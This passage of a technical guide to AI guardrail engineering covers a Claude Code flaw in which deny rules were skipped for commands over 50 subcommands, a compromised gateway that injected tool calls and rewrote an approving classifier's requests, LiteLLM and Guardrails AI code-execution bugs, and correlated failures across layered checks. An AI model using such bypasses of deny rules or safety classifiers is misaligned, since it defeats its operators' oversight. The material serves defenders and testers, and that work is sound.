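Limiting the amount of checking saves time and computing, but the product needs a sound rule for whatever exceeds the limit. Claude Code had such a limit in early 2026. A shell command can join many smaller commands, and Claude Code analyzed each one separately. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), complex commands made the interface freeze, so Anthropic capped the analysis at 50 subcommands. Above the cap, Claude Code asked the user for permission. The code included a comment on the choice of number: "Fifty is generous: legitimate user commands don't split that wide."

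The comment also called asking the user a safe default, which is reasonable for a command that no rule covers. But a deny rule should block a command without asking, and the program never checked the user's deny rules when a command had more than 50 subcommands.

The security company Adversa AI found the fault after Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on March 31. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code refused to run a forbidden program when it was the whole command, but offered to run it as part of a command that exceeded the cap. The prompt included a notice that the command had too many parts to check individually, but no mention that a deny rule applied to one of them.

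The number 50 came from an assumption about commands that people type. An agent writes much longer ones, and instructions hidden in a project's files can influence what it writes. During the tests, the model itself refused to run some obviously malicious commands, but a better-disguised one might have got past it.

The frozen interface is a better explanation for the fault than the cost of tokens, which the title of Adversa AI's post blames. The evidence for token cost is weak because ordinary code compares commands with deny rules, and the post itself describes that comparison as cheap.

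Asking the user to approve a command is weaker than refusing it, even when a person is present, because users approve most of the requests they see. In automated use, such as a build server that runs the agent overnight, nobody is there to answer, so the product must either approve the command or stop working. Adversa AI says that Claude Code approved such commands automatically when it ran without a user, but the tests in Adversa's post cover only interactive use.

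Adversa AI's best proposed fix was to check every subcommand against the deny rules first and cap only the slower analysis that follows. This keeps the interface responsive without weakening any rule. A newer parser in the leaked code already checked the deny rules before it stopped analyzing a complex command, but according to Adversa AI, the public version did not use it.

It is less clear when Anthropic fixed the public version. On April 4, Adversa AI wrote that version 2.1.90 seemed to contain the fix. But Adversa relied on a line in Anthropic's changelog about PowerShell, a different shell, and no entry between late March and April 18 mentions the limit of 50. By November, Anthropic's documentation stated that a deny rule applies if any subcommand matches it, including one nested inside another command.

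Other parts of Claude Code had also wrongly turned refusals into prompts. Version 2.1.98 fixed this for deny rules on certain piped commands, and version 2.1.101 fixed a case in which a user's own checking script could downgrade a refusal to a prompt. A reviewer should therefore check every place where a product's code falls back to prompting the user, and confirm that it applies the deny rules first.

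The current version of Claude Code still asks for approval of any command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis can't parse commands of that length. For unattended use, Anthropic (2026) added a setting on November 6 that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. On November 3, it had added an option that blocks an action if a developer's own check on it fails.

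### Setting a budget

A budget sets a limit on each resource a check can use and specifies what the product does when a check reaches it. Developers should base the limits on their own traffic, including text that agents write, so that legitimate requests rarely reach them.

**Input size.** The product should apply the limit both before and after decoding and normalizing the input. If the input exceeds the limit, the product should refuse it or split it into overlapping parts and check them all. If invisible material counts toward the limit, an attacker could use up the limit with it. Claude Code had a similar flaw before version 2.1.105, when styling code on some web pages used up its allowance for page content before the program reached the actual text.

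**Time.** The limit should cover all attempts at a check combined, because retries multiply the wait. But limiting retries can cause more failures. On April 15, Anthropic capped some of Claude Code's retries to the main model after they had caused waits of several minutes. It removed the cap a day later because it led to more outright failures when the service was overloaded.

A time limit also has to stop the check itself. If the gateway only stops waiting, the judge keeps generating text and occupying the server, and each retry adds another running judge. Pattern filters are harder to stop because, in many Python and JavaScript programs, a backtracking engine prevents the program's timer from running until the match is over. Developers can avoid this with a linear-time engine, or run the filter in a separate process that the operating system can terminate.

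Time limits can also have bugs. Claude Code's shell tool accepted limits far above its documented maximum until version 2.1.110. Until version 2.1.113, a message about one tool call could disable the timer on another call running at the same time.

A judge needs a token limit that covers both its reasoning and its verdict. In the study's coding agent, a normal check used about 84 reasoning tokens, and the most effective planted text raised the average to roughly 2,200. A limit of 500 would have allowed about six times the normal amount and still cut off most of the excess. Hard but legitimate cases may need more tokens than average, so the limit should be based on the longest checks in ordinary use. If the judge reaches the limit without a verdict, the product should treat the check as failed.

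Without a limit for each customer, one customer can occupy the whole service by sending many requests at once that take a lot of computing to check. If the service can run ten checks at a time and each customer may use at most two, a single attacker leaves at least eight for everyone else. An attacker with five accounts could still fill all ten, so new or free accounts should also share a common limit. These limits help less when agents from many customers read the same poisoned page, because the total can exceed the service's capacity even if each customer stays within its limit. In that case, only the time and token limits on each check contain the damage.

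The table shows a possible budget for the shop's assistant. The numbers are only examples.

| What the budget limits | Maximum | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat message | 10,000 characters | The assistant asks the customer to shorten it |
| Text extracted from a receipt | 50,000 characters | The text does not reach the model, and an employee reads the receipt |
| Pattern filter | 50 milliseconds | The product refuses the message and alerts the developers |
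| Reasoning in the off-topic check | 500 tokens | The question goes through, and the product records the failure |
| Reasoning in the check for planted instructions | 500 tokens | The product holds back the receipt's text |
| All checks on a cancellation, including retries | 5 seconds | The cancellation goes into the queue |
| Checks running at once for one customer | 2 | Further requests wait up to 10 seconds, then return an error |

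The two reasoning limits are the same number but lead to different outcomes, which follow the shop's earlier choices for failed checks. No outcome in the table depends on the customer's permission, because the customer may be the attacker.

### The noisy-neighbor test

Cloud engineers call a customer whose heavy use slows down others on the same system a "noisy neighbor". A noisy-neighbor test shows whether the budget prevents this. One test customer sends the most demanding requests the budget permits, as fast as possible, while several others send ordinary requests. The tester then compares the ordinary customers' waiting times with and without the heavy customer. Averages can hide long delays, so the tester should compare the slowest 1% of ordinary requests. The tester should also confirm that every ordinary request was fully checked, since a product that fails open under load can stay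 fast by skipping checks.

A tester can check the limits without a real attack by replacing the judge, on a copy of the product, with a small program that always takes the maximum time and uses the maximum number of tokens. For pattern filters, the tester can send texts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters and plot the processor time. If the time quadruples whenever the length doubles, the filter has a problem that may not show up in ordinary traffic. Some of the texts should almost match the pattern, because near matches cause the most retries in a backtracking engine.

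Each limit also needs two test requests, one just below it and one just above it, both containing a marked phrase that the check normally blocks. The product should block the phrase as usual in the first request and take the action specified in the budget for the second. In the version of Claude Code that Adversa AI examined, a deny rule would have passed this test at 50 subcommands and failed it at 51.

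After the heavy customer stops sending requests, the tester should watch how quickly the service recovers. If its processors stay busy long after the last request has timed out, the service is still running checks that the time limit should have stopped.

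## Protecting the code that runs the checks

Many guardrails load rules or plug-ins written by other people, as well as the text they check. If any of this material can make the guardrail run an attacker's code, the attacker can change its verdicts instead of having to get a message past the check. They can also read what other customers send and use the access keys the process holds.

### What a gateway gives an attacker

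A keyword filter inside one application usually has access only to what that application can reach, but a gateway often serves a whole company, so a flaw in one guardrail can expose every product behind it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker would find on a LiteLLM server: the gateway's master key, its database password and the keys for every model provider the company uses. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same server. Prompts and responses pass through the gateway in readable form, often with pasted source code, customer data or passwords. If the gateway connects agents to tools, it also holds the credentials for those tools.

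An attacker who controls the gateway can also alter responses on their way to an agent. Obsidian's researchers demonstrated this with Claude Code, which they had connected to its model through a compromised gateway. When the developer typed a single word, the gateway replaced the model's answer with a tool call the researchers had chosen, and Claude Code ran it on the developer's machine. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier approves each tool call, but the classifier's requests passed through the same gateway, and the researchers rewrote them to make the action look acceptable.

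### The LiteLLM guardrail tester

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails as short Python functions. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail*, these functions return the same verdicts as the gateway's other checks and can also flag content without blocking it. Administrators can try out a new function by sending it to a test endpoint on the server, which runs the code and returns the result.

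Because this endpoint exists to run submitted code, its safety depended on its sandbox. LiteLLM's developers had built their own, which refused any code containing forbidden words. Like other text deny-lists, it could be bypassed. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) credits Markus Vervier of that security company with finding a way around the filter on February 13, 2026. Code that escaped had all the permissions of the gateway process. In LiteLLM's default Docker image (a package containing the program and everything it needs to run), that process ran as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system.

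LiteLLM acknowledged the report on February 18 and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. After sending several reminders, X41 D-Sec also informed a private mailing list for Linux distributors, which limits how long flaws reported to it can stay secret. That limit expired on April 8, and X41 published its advisory although no patch was available. The advisory's workarounds were to block the test endpoint, give the master key only to trusted administrators, keep the management interface off untrusted networks and stop running the gateway as root.

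On April 15, LiteLLM's developers replaced the word filter with RestrictedPython, an open-source library that analyzes the code's structure and permits only part of Python. According to Obsidian Security, the new sandbox shipped on April 22 in version 1.83.10-stable. That was 68 days after Vervier's discovery and two weeks after the details became public.

The current sandbox refuses imports, file access and attempts to run further code. Guardrails can still make web requests, but by default they can't contact private network addresses or the address where cloud servers get their credentials. Each run stops after 30 seconds unless the administrator sets another limit. These restrictions are much stronger than a word filter, but according to LiteLLM, the functions run on the gateway's own threads, next to its keys, so a flaw in the new sandbox could expose the same secrets again. A guardrail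 can also send the text it reads to any public address, so anyone who can write a guardrail can copy all the traffic it covers.

### Who could reach the tester, and which version fixes it

LiteLLM fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-40217, in version 1.83.10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) gives that version, and Obsidian's timeline places the new sandbox in it. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) reproduces LiteLLM's advisory, whose text gives the fixed version as 1.83.11. But the advisory links to 1.83.10 as the patched release, and OSV lists versions 1.81.8 to 1.83.9 as affected.

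The advisory also says that reaching the endpoint in default configurations requires a proxy-admin credential, such as the master key, which gives full control of the gateway. The CVSS version 4.0 score of 7.5 matches the advisory because it is based on an attacker with high-level access, while the version 3.1 score of 8.8 is based on one with low-level access.

For a time, two more flaws in how LiteLLM handled permissions, CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102, let ordinary users get that access. Obsidian Security found that when users created an access key, they could specify which parts of the gateway it could access, and LiteLLM didn't check whether their role allowed this access. Users could also edit their own account records, including the field that stored their role. Some of the code behind the gateway's first permission check relied on that check alone. Obsidian rates the severity of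 the full attack chain, from ordinary user to running code on the server, at 9.9.

Version 1.83.14-stable was the first to include all the fixes. Obsidian dates this release to April 25, while The Hacker News (2026) gives GitHub's date of May 2. A company that stopped at 1.83.10 had the new sandbox but lacked some of the permission fixes.

The production endpoints, which save a guardrail and apply it to real traffic, were initially less protected than the tester because they had no word filter. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists version 1.82.0 as the fix and adds that LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator if nobody had configured a master key. For companies that can't upgrade, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* recommends setting a master key and restricting these endpoints to trusted administrators. The flaw's severity score is 4.7 because its vector rates the losses as small, even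 though the description mentions arbitrary code execution and exposed secrets. An operator who patches in order of score would probably reach it late.

These version numbers are minimums. LiteLLM fixed a separate authentication bypass in version 1.84.0 and has announced several weeks of further fixes after a review by Trail of Bits.

Upgrading also doesn't remove anything an attacker has already installed. Obsidian advises operators to review every custom guardrail and every account with administrator rights. They should also inspect LiteLLM's callbacks, which are extensions that run on each request. Callbacks loaded from the configuration file don't appear in the administrator's console, so an attacker could hide one in that file. Obsidian recommends treating administrator rights as access to the server itself, because LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators register tool servers that the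 gateway starts as local programs.

### Attempts on decoy servers

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* provides some evidence that attackers are interested in the flaw. Between April 15 and May 24, 2026, the company's decoy servers recorded 569 requests to the test endpoint, 520 of which were identical probes on the first day. The senders tried 47 different guessed keys over the whole period.

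The probes began on the day LiteLLM's developers merged the new sandbox into their public code, a week before the stable release. The change may have alerted attackers, but X41's advisory had already been public for a week, so the timing doesn't show what prompted the probes.

These were attempts on decoys, not confirmed breaches, so they don't show how many real gateways had an exposed test endpoint and a guessable key. There is evidence of real attacks using other LiteLLM flaws. According to The Hacker News, attackers exploited a flaw in the gateway's database queries within 36 hours of its disclosure in April. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another flaw, in the gateway's tool connections, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

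LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Organizations with access to the registry can upgrade before attackers can study the patch. Those that use only the public releases learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers, so they need to be able to upgrade quickly.

### Two flaws in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python framework for assembling guardrails from ready-made checks, called validators. Two of its flaws let an attacker run code through files that a developer could easily mistake for ordinary data.

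The first, CVE-2024-45858, involved rule files that list the validators a product should use and their settings. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) explains that the framework evaluated some of these settings as Python code. An attacker would have to persuade someone to load a malicious file, for instance by recommending it on a forum, and its code would then run on that person's machine. The severity score is 7.8, reflecting a high impact but also the need for a user to load the file.

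HiddenLayer, a security company, first contacted the developers on July 8, 2024. The developers released the fix in version 0.5.10 on September 17, the day before HiddenLayer published its advisory. HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) includes every later version up to 0.5.9.

The general fix for this type of flaw is to read settings with a parser that accepts only plain values, such as numbers, text and lists. If a file contains anything else, the program should not load it.

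The other flaw, CVE-2026-31233, affects the installation of validators from Guardrails Hub, the project's online catalogue. The framework downloads a manifest, a file that describes the package, and runs a script named in it without proper validation, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to publish a malicious package to the Hub, and a victim must install it.

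GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) scores this flaw at 9.8, using a vector in which the attacker needs no privileges and no user has to act. This vector doesn't fit the description well, because the attack requires both publishing rights and an installation. The older flaw's score accounted for the victim's action, so the gap between 7.8 and 9.8 exaggerates the difference between the two flaws.

It is unclear whether the developers have fixed the installation flaw. The records list all versions up to 0.6.7 as affected. GitLab's entry, updated on May 27, lists no available solution, and OSV's *Guardrails AI contains a code injection vulnerability in its Hub package installation* (2026) doesn't name a fixed version. The project has since released more versions, including 0.10.2, but neither database shows whether these still run the script in the same way. Until the developers clarify this, teams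 should install validators in a disposable container without credentials and read the script first. Many package managers also run installation scripts, so the same precautions are useful for other software.

LiteLLM and Guardrails AI both made the mistake of treating configuration as trusted code. In all three cases, whoever wrote the configuration could do anything that the process reading it was allowed to do. LiteLLM's tester accepted code openly and relied on a word filter to make it harmless. The rule file and the manifest looked like data, so a developer might have been less suspicious of them than of a program from the same stranger.

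### When the published package is malicious

A product that handles its configuration safely can still be dangerous if someone tampers with the release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on March 24, 2026 to PyPI, the public catalogue from which most Python developers install packages. The malicious code looked for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, confirms in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that both versions were compromised.

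This was a supply-chain failure, meaning the problem arose in how the software reached its users. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository, so customers could not have caught the problem by reviewing the source there.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran while building its software. The build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read these credentials, and the attacker used them to upload the malicious packages.

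Anyone who requested the latest version of the LiteLLM gateway from PyPI during the attack could have received a malicious one, including people who installed it only because another package needed it. The official Docker image was safe because its developers had pinned each dependency to an exact version.

Guardrails AI suffered a similar attack on May 11. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an attacker published a malicious version 0.10.1, which security researchers identified within about two hours. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 are unaffected. Gurucul, a security company, reports that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) describes the malicious code as a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages the victim can publish.

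After the March attack, LiteLLM began to separate its build steps, replace stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones and sign its Docker images. But on October 21, an attacker used LiteLLM's compromised release pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a Docker image. This put at risk customers who had been safe in March because they used the Docker image. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped them, because a signature shows only that a release came from the pipeline. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers can no longer steal that key, but a compromised pipeline could still sign a malicious release.

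### A hardening checklist

The cases suggest seven measures for a team that builds or operates a guardrail layer.

1. Treat configuration as data. The program that loads it should accept only the fields and types of value it expects. A reviewer can test this by entering a harmless calculation where a setting should be a plain number. The program should reject the file; if it works out the answer, it is evaluating code.

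2. Isolate any code that customers or outside developers supply. It should run in a separate container that receives text and returns a verdict, with no provider keys and no network access beyond a short list of addresses. LiteLLM's interface for outside guardrails makes this possible, because the check runs on another server. That server still sees the traffic it checks, so it needs protection too.

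3. Run the gateway under an unprivileged account that can't change its own program files or install software. This doesn't protect the provider keys, which the gateway has to read in order to work. It does make it harder for an attacker to alter the gateway permanently.

4. Use keys that nobody can guess. The installer should generate a random master key, and the gateway should refuse to start if the key is missing or matches an example from the documentation. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker with 47 guesses, or 47 billion, has practically no chance.

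5. Keep administrative endpoints off the public internet, and disable test endpoints in production. The reviewer should try to reach them from outside the company's network. Each endpoint should also check the caller's role itself, so that a mistake in the first permission check doesn't open everything behind it.

6. Pin and verify packages. The team should record the exact version and hash of every package, including the packages that others depend on and the tools in its build system. It can also wait a few days before installing a new release, which would have avoided both the March and May attacks. But a delay is dangerous when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. An urgent fix should therefore have a faster route, in which someone reviews the changes before installation.

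7. Keep few secrets in the process. Each product should have its own provider key with a spending limit, and the team should practice replacing the keys. A check should receive only the fields it needs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that when a custom guardrail returned the entire request, the gateway copied access keys into its logs in plain text. People with access to the logs or monitoring data could read them without attacking anything.

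The table shows which of these measures would have helped in each case.

| Case | What could have stopped it | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's guardrail tester | Against outsiders, an unguessable key or a private endpoint | Isolation, an unprivileged account and fewer secrets |
| Guardrails AI's rule file | Treating configuration as data | Isolation and fewer secrets on the developer's machine |
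| Guardrails AI's install script | Treating the manifest as data, so that it can't start a script | Installation in a container without credentials |
| LiteLLM's March packages | Pinning an earlier version | Fewer secrets and restricted network access |
| Guardrails AI's May package | Pinning an earlier version | Fewer secrets and restricted network access |
| LiteLLM's October release | Pinning an earlier version; checking the signature would not have helped | Fewer secrets and restricted network access |

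A team already running a gateway should start with the master key and the administrative endpoints, because it can usually fix both by changing settings. Isolating custom guardrails takes more work, since someone has to move the code to another container and decide what happens when that container is down. Isolation is worth the effort where many people can write guardrails, because the team can't review every function they write as carefully as its own code.

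## Estimating what several layers add and testing them together

Defense in depth means using several protective layers, because no single check catches everything and a second should catch some of what the first misses. Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. In that case, three checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

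### One fault behind three checks

Suppose a shared fault disables all three checks for some harmful requests, and the product lets those requests through. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that the fault affects, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the miss rates of the three checks the rest of the time, the combined miss rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

If the fault affects 2% of harmful requests, the result is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the 0.1% that multiplication alone gives. The table shows the effect of different improvements. All the numbers are illustrative.

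| Situation | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks that each miss 10% | 0.10% |
| The same checks, with a shared fault on 2% of harmful requests | 2.10% |
| The same fault, with a fourth 10% check added | 2.01% |
| The same fault, with three checks that each miss only 5% | 2.01% |
| The original three checks, with the fault on 1% of harmful requests | 1.10% |

Adding or improving classifiers hardly reduces the misses here, while halving the reach of the shared fault nearly halves them. The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs by chance, so it doesn't apply if an attacker can trigger the fault at will.

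To find shared causes of failure, a reviewer can list everything each check needs to return a correct verdict, then look for items that appear more than once. If every check runs in one gateway, a routing mistake can skip them all. If one step extracts the text for all the checks, none of them receives what that step leaves out. A common timeout policy can make all the checks time out during the same slowdown. Checks from one vendor can go down together, and one deployment can send the same faulty configuration to every server. Failing closed protects against a shared fault only if the product detects the fault. A broken connection leads to a refusal, but when text is missing, the checks return an ordinary verdict of "harmless".

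Shared vendors can be hard to spot. TrueFoundry's built-in checks for personal data and prompt injection both run on Microsoft's Azure services, while its content moderation runs on OpenAI's. TrueFoundry also offers Azure's prompt-injection check as a separate product, so a customer who added it as a second check would be running the same service twice.

A single setting can also make several layers fail together. TrueFoundry doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed answers, so a developer who turns on streaming to make a chat feel faster disables every output check in the gateway.

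### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two American universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs.

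Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

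People working separately made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the teams did not prevent this. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application. Their result meant that a redundant system might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that redundancy was useless.

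AI-written programs show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents running various models. They counted 429 inputs on which programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program. Another study, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes, found that a vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

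### Guardrails that miss the same requests

Guardrails usually let a request through only if every check misses it, whereas these programs vote. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often every check misses when the checks are on agents' actions. Yang tested a layer of 174 pattern rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 actions that a guardrail should block.

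Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The pattern rules missed 13.4% on their own, but combined with one of these judges they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Adding the rules to that judge therefore caught more than adding the other judge did, even though the rules missed more on their own. Using different vendors didn't solve the problem, because a third vendor's judge overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single vendor did with each other.

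Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two correlated checks that examine the same input:

combined miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, which leaves only the product, and 1 if the checks always miss the same requests. Yang's two judges had a correlation of about 0.43.

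In Yang's tests, nobody adapted the actions to defeat the guardrails, as a real attacker would. Any correlation between the rules and the judges was too small to detect, but the data were too sparse to establish that they were independent. On another team's set of shell commands, the rules and the judges overlapped by roughly half the maximum possible amount. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written to cover. Even if rules that weak were independent of the judge, they would still let through about half of the harmful actions it missed.

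A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it adds. Yang extended the rules with a package for cloud systems, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But every combination of three judges had already blocked all of the newly blocked actions.

The miss rate also depends on whether the evaluation counts those requests for review as catches. One judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions when referrals to a person counted, and 9.8% when they didn't. A product without human reviewers should use the higher figure.

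Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around two open models, using attacks that adapted to the defenses. They also estimated the full stack's performance from tests of single layers. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got through than they had estimated. The stack also refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with an estimated 60%. Many of those prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer refusals, but the difference between the estimates and the results is a good reason to test the assembled product.

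A layer's strength also depended on the kind of attack. The most effective layer, a classifier, let through 3% of one kind and 19% of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't attribute the correlation between layers to the layers' design, because some harmful requests are easier to get past any defense. For someone deciding which checks to buy, the cause of the correlation matters little.

### Whether another layer is worth its risks

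A correlated layer can still be useful. Yang's second judge cut misses from 10.5% to 5.2%, which may justify its cost if one miss could do serious damage. A new layer is best judged by how many harmful requests it blocks that the existing layers let through.

The objection to adding filters is that each one also adds attack surface, meaning code that an attacker can reach and exploit. This happened with LiteLLM's guardrail tester, which let attackers run code on the gateway. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can also make a system less reliable, because it adds components that can break. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) makes the same point about features meant to improve reliability, which add complexity and therefore new ways to fail.

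The seriousness of the objection depends on what a compromised check could do. A filter that runs inside the gateway process can expose the provider keys, so it might create a larger risk than it removes. An attacker who takes over an isolated filter can still read the text it handles and return false verdicts. A false approval leaves the product roughly as protected as it was before the team added the filter, as long as the other layers still run and don't rely on the filter's verdict. A false refusal can still take the product down if the filter is allowed to block.

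A layer that blocks nothing new isn't worth even a small risk. At least on those test actions, Yang's cloud package would have blocked nothing new for a product that already had three judges, though it might be valuable to a product with no judge.

### Limits that don't depend on the text

Permissions and network restrictions fail for different reasons than content filters do. A filter has to recognize harmful text, so the right wording can get past it, and wording that gets past one filter often gets past another. But if the shop's assistant uses a database account that can cancel only the current customer's orders, no message can make it cancel someone else's. An agent that can connect only to the shop's own servers can't send customer data elsewhere, even if a receipt contains instructions to do so.

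Administrators can misconfigure these limits by granting too much access, forgetting to withdraw it, or continuing to allow an address that forwards data to others. Like a sandbox, the limits can't stop the misuse of permitted actions. Yang did not test permission systems, so the case for their independence is based on how they work rather than on measurements.

How much protection a limit adds also depends on where it runs. TrueFoundry can refuse every tool call that a written policy doesn't allow, but this check runs in the same gateway as the content filters, so traffic that bypasses the gateway avoids both. The shop would get more protection by also setting the permission in the database and the network rule in the cloud provider's firewall.

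### Testing the whole product

A combined test starts with two sets of requests, one that the product should block and one that it should allow. The team runs both sets through a complete copy of the product, then repeats the run with each component replaced in turn by a stand-in that always approves. They use a stand-in because stopping a check can trigger a refusal and hide the result.

If removing a component lets no additional harmful requests through, the component may be redundant. If many get through, the product depends on that component alone to stop them, and the team should consider adding a second barrier of a different kind. The team should also test components that several layers share, for example by making the text-extraction step return empty text and seeing whether any check detects the failure.

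Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* describes Acteon, a gateway that checks actions before forwarding them, and its ready-made stand-ins for that check. One always approves, another records everything it receives, and a third simulates failures. A team can use them to test how the product behaves when the check is missing or down, and to see what text the check would have examined, without changing the rest of the product.

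A small test set can't show that a miss rate is very low. If a system misses none of *n* independent tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In one of the three collections in Yang's test set, every combination of the rules and one judge caught all 129 harmful actions. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.3%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

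Another test compares the values the checker reads from an input with those read by the program that acts on it. The team sends varied harmless inputs, such as accented names, empty fields and long receipts, and logs both sets of values. Any difference is a fault to investigate. Generating many inputs automatically helps, because short tests can miss rare faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, all 45 faults were in programs that had already passed 200 tests.

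The team should add a permanent test for every fault it fixes and rerun that test after each upgrade. The same collection should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as medical questions, security lessons and violent fiction, as tianpan.co recommends. Without them, the team may not notice that a stricter classifier blocks legitimate requests until customers complain. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare turned the lessons into written coding rules, and AI reviewers now check every code change against them.

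### An emergency switch that caused an outage

Operators need a way to turn off a faulty check quickly, and they need to test it. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare used a switch of this kind that had worked many times before, and doing so caused an outage for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing the amount it holds, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a different system, which changes settings across the whole network within seconds.

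The switch worked by skipping a rule. Cloudflare had often used it, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The firewall skipped the rule correctly, but later code tried to read the results of the skipped rules, which did not exist, and stopped with an error. Affected websites returned error pages for about 25 minutes, until the engineers had reversed the change. The bug had been in the code for years. A newer version of the proxy, written in a language that prevents this kind of mistake, did not have the problem.

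A team should therefore test its emergency switch on every type of check it is supposed to disable, send ordinary requests to see whether the rest of the product still works, and then turn the check back on. The test should also cover the decision about what replaces the check. For example, if the shop turns off its filter for planted instructions, it will accept receipts unchecked unless it also stops uploads.

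Cloudflare's switch also took effect everywhere at once, although this use of it was not urgent. Routine changes can go to a small share of traffic first, with the instant route reserved for emergencies. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if a problem appeared. It had also given staff backup access to 18 key services for use during an outage, and more than 200 people practiced using that access in a drill on April 7.

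### Measuring the checks in operation

Tests show how the product behaved when tested. To detect later failures, operators need at least four measurements, preferably separate for each check and route. The thresholds below are examples to adjust to a product's own traffic.

| Measurement | Example alert | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests with a completed verdict | Below 99.9% over 15 minutes | Skipped checks, routing changes, outages |
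| Errors by cause | One cause affects more than 1% of checks over 5 minutes | Expired keys, malformed replies, timeouts that an attacker triggers |
| Latency | The slowest 1% of checks use more than 80% of the time limit for 10 minutes | Overload, or text that makes a judge reason for longer |
| Block rate | Less than half or more than double the rate at the same hour a week earlier | Faulty rules, a changed classifier, an attack |

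The share of completed verdicts is the most useful of the four, but the easiest to get wrong. Its denominator must be the number of requests that should have been checked, and a guardrail can't count requests that never reach it. LiteLLM's *Prometheus metrics* states that the guardrail figures appear only when guardrails run. An operator can divide those figures by the gateway's separate count of all requests, after excluding routes that need no check. To find traffic that bypasses the gateway, the operator can compare the gateway's count with the model provider's usage records.

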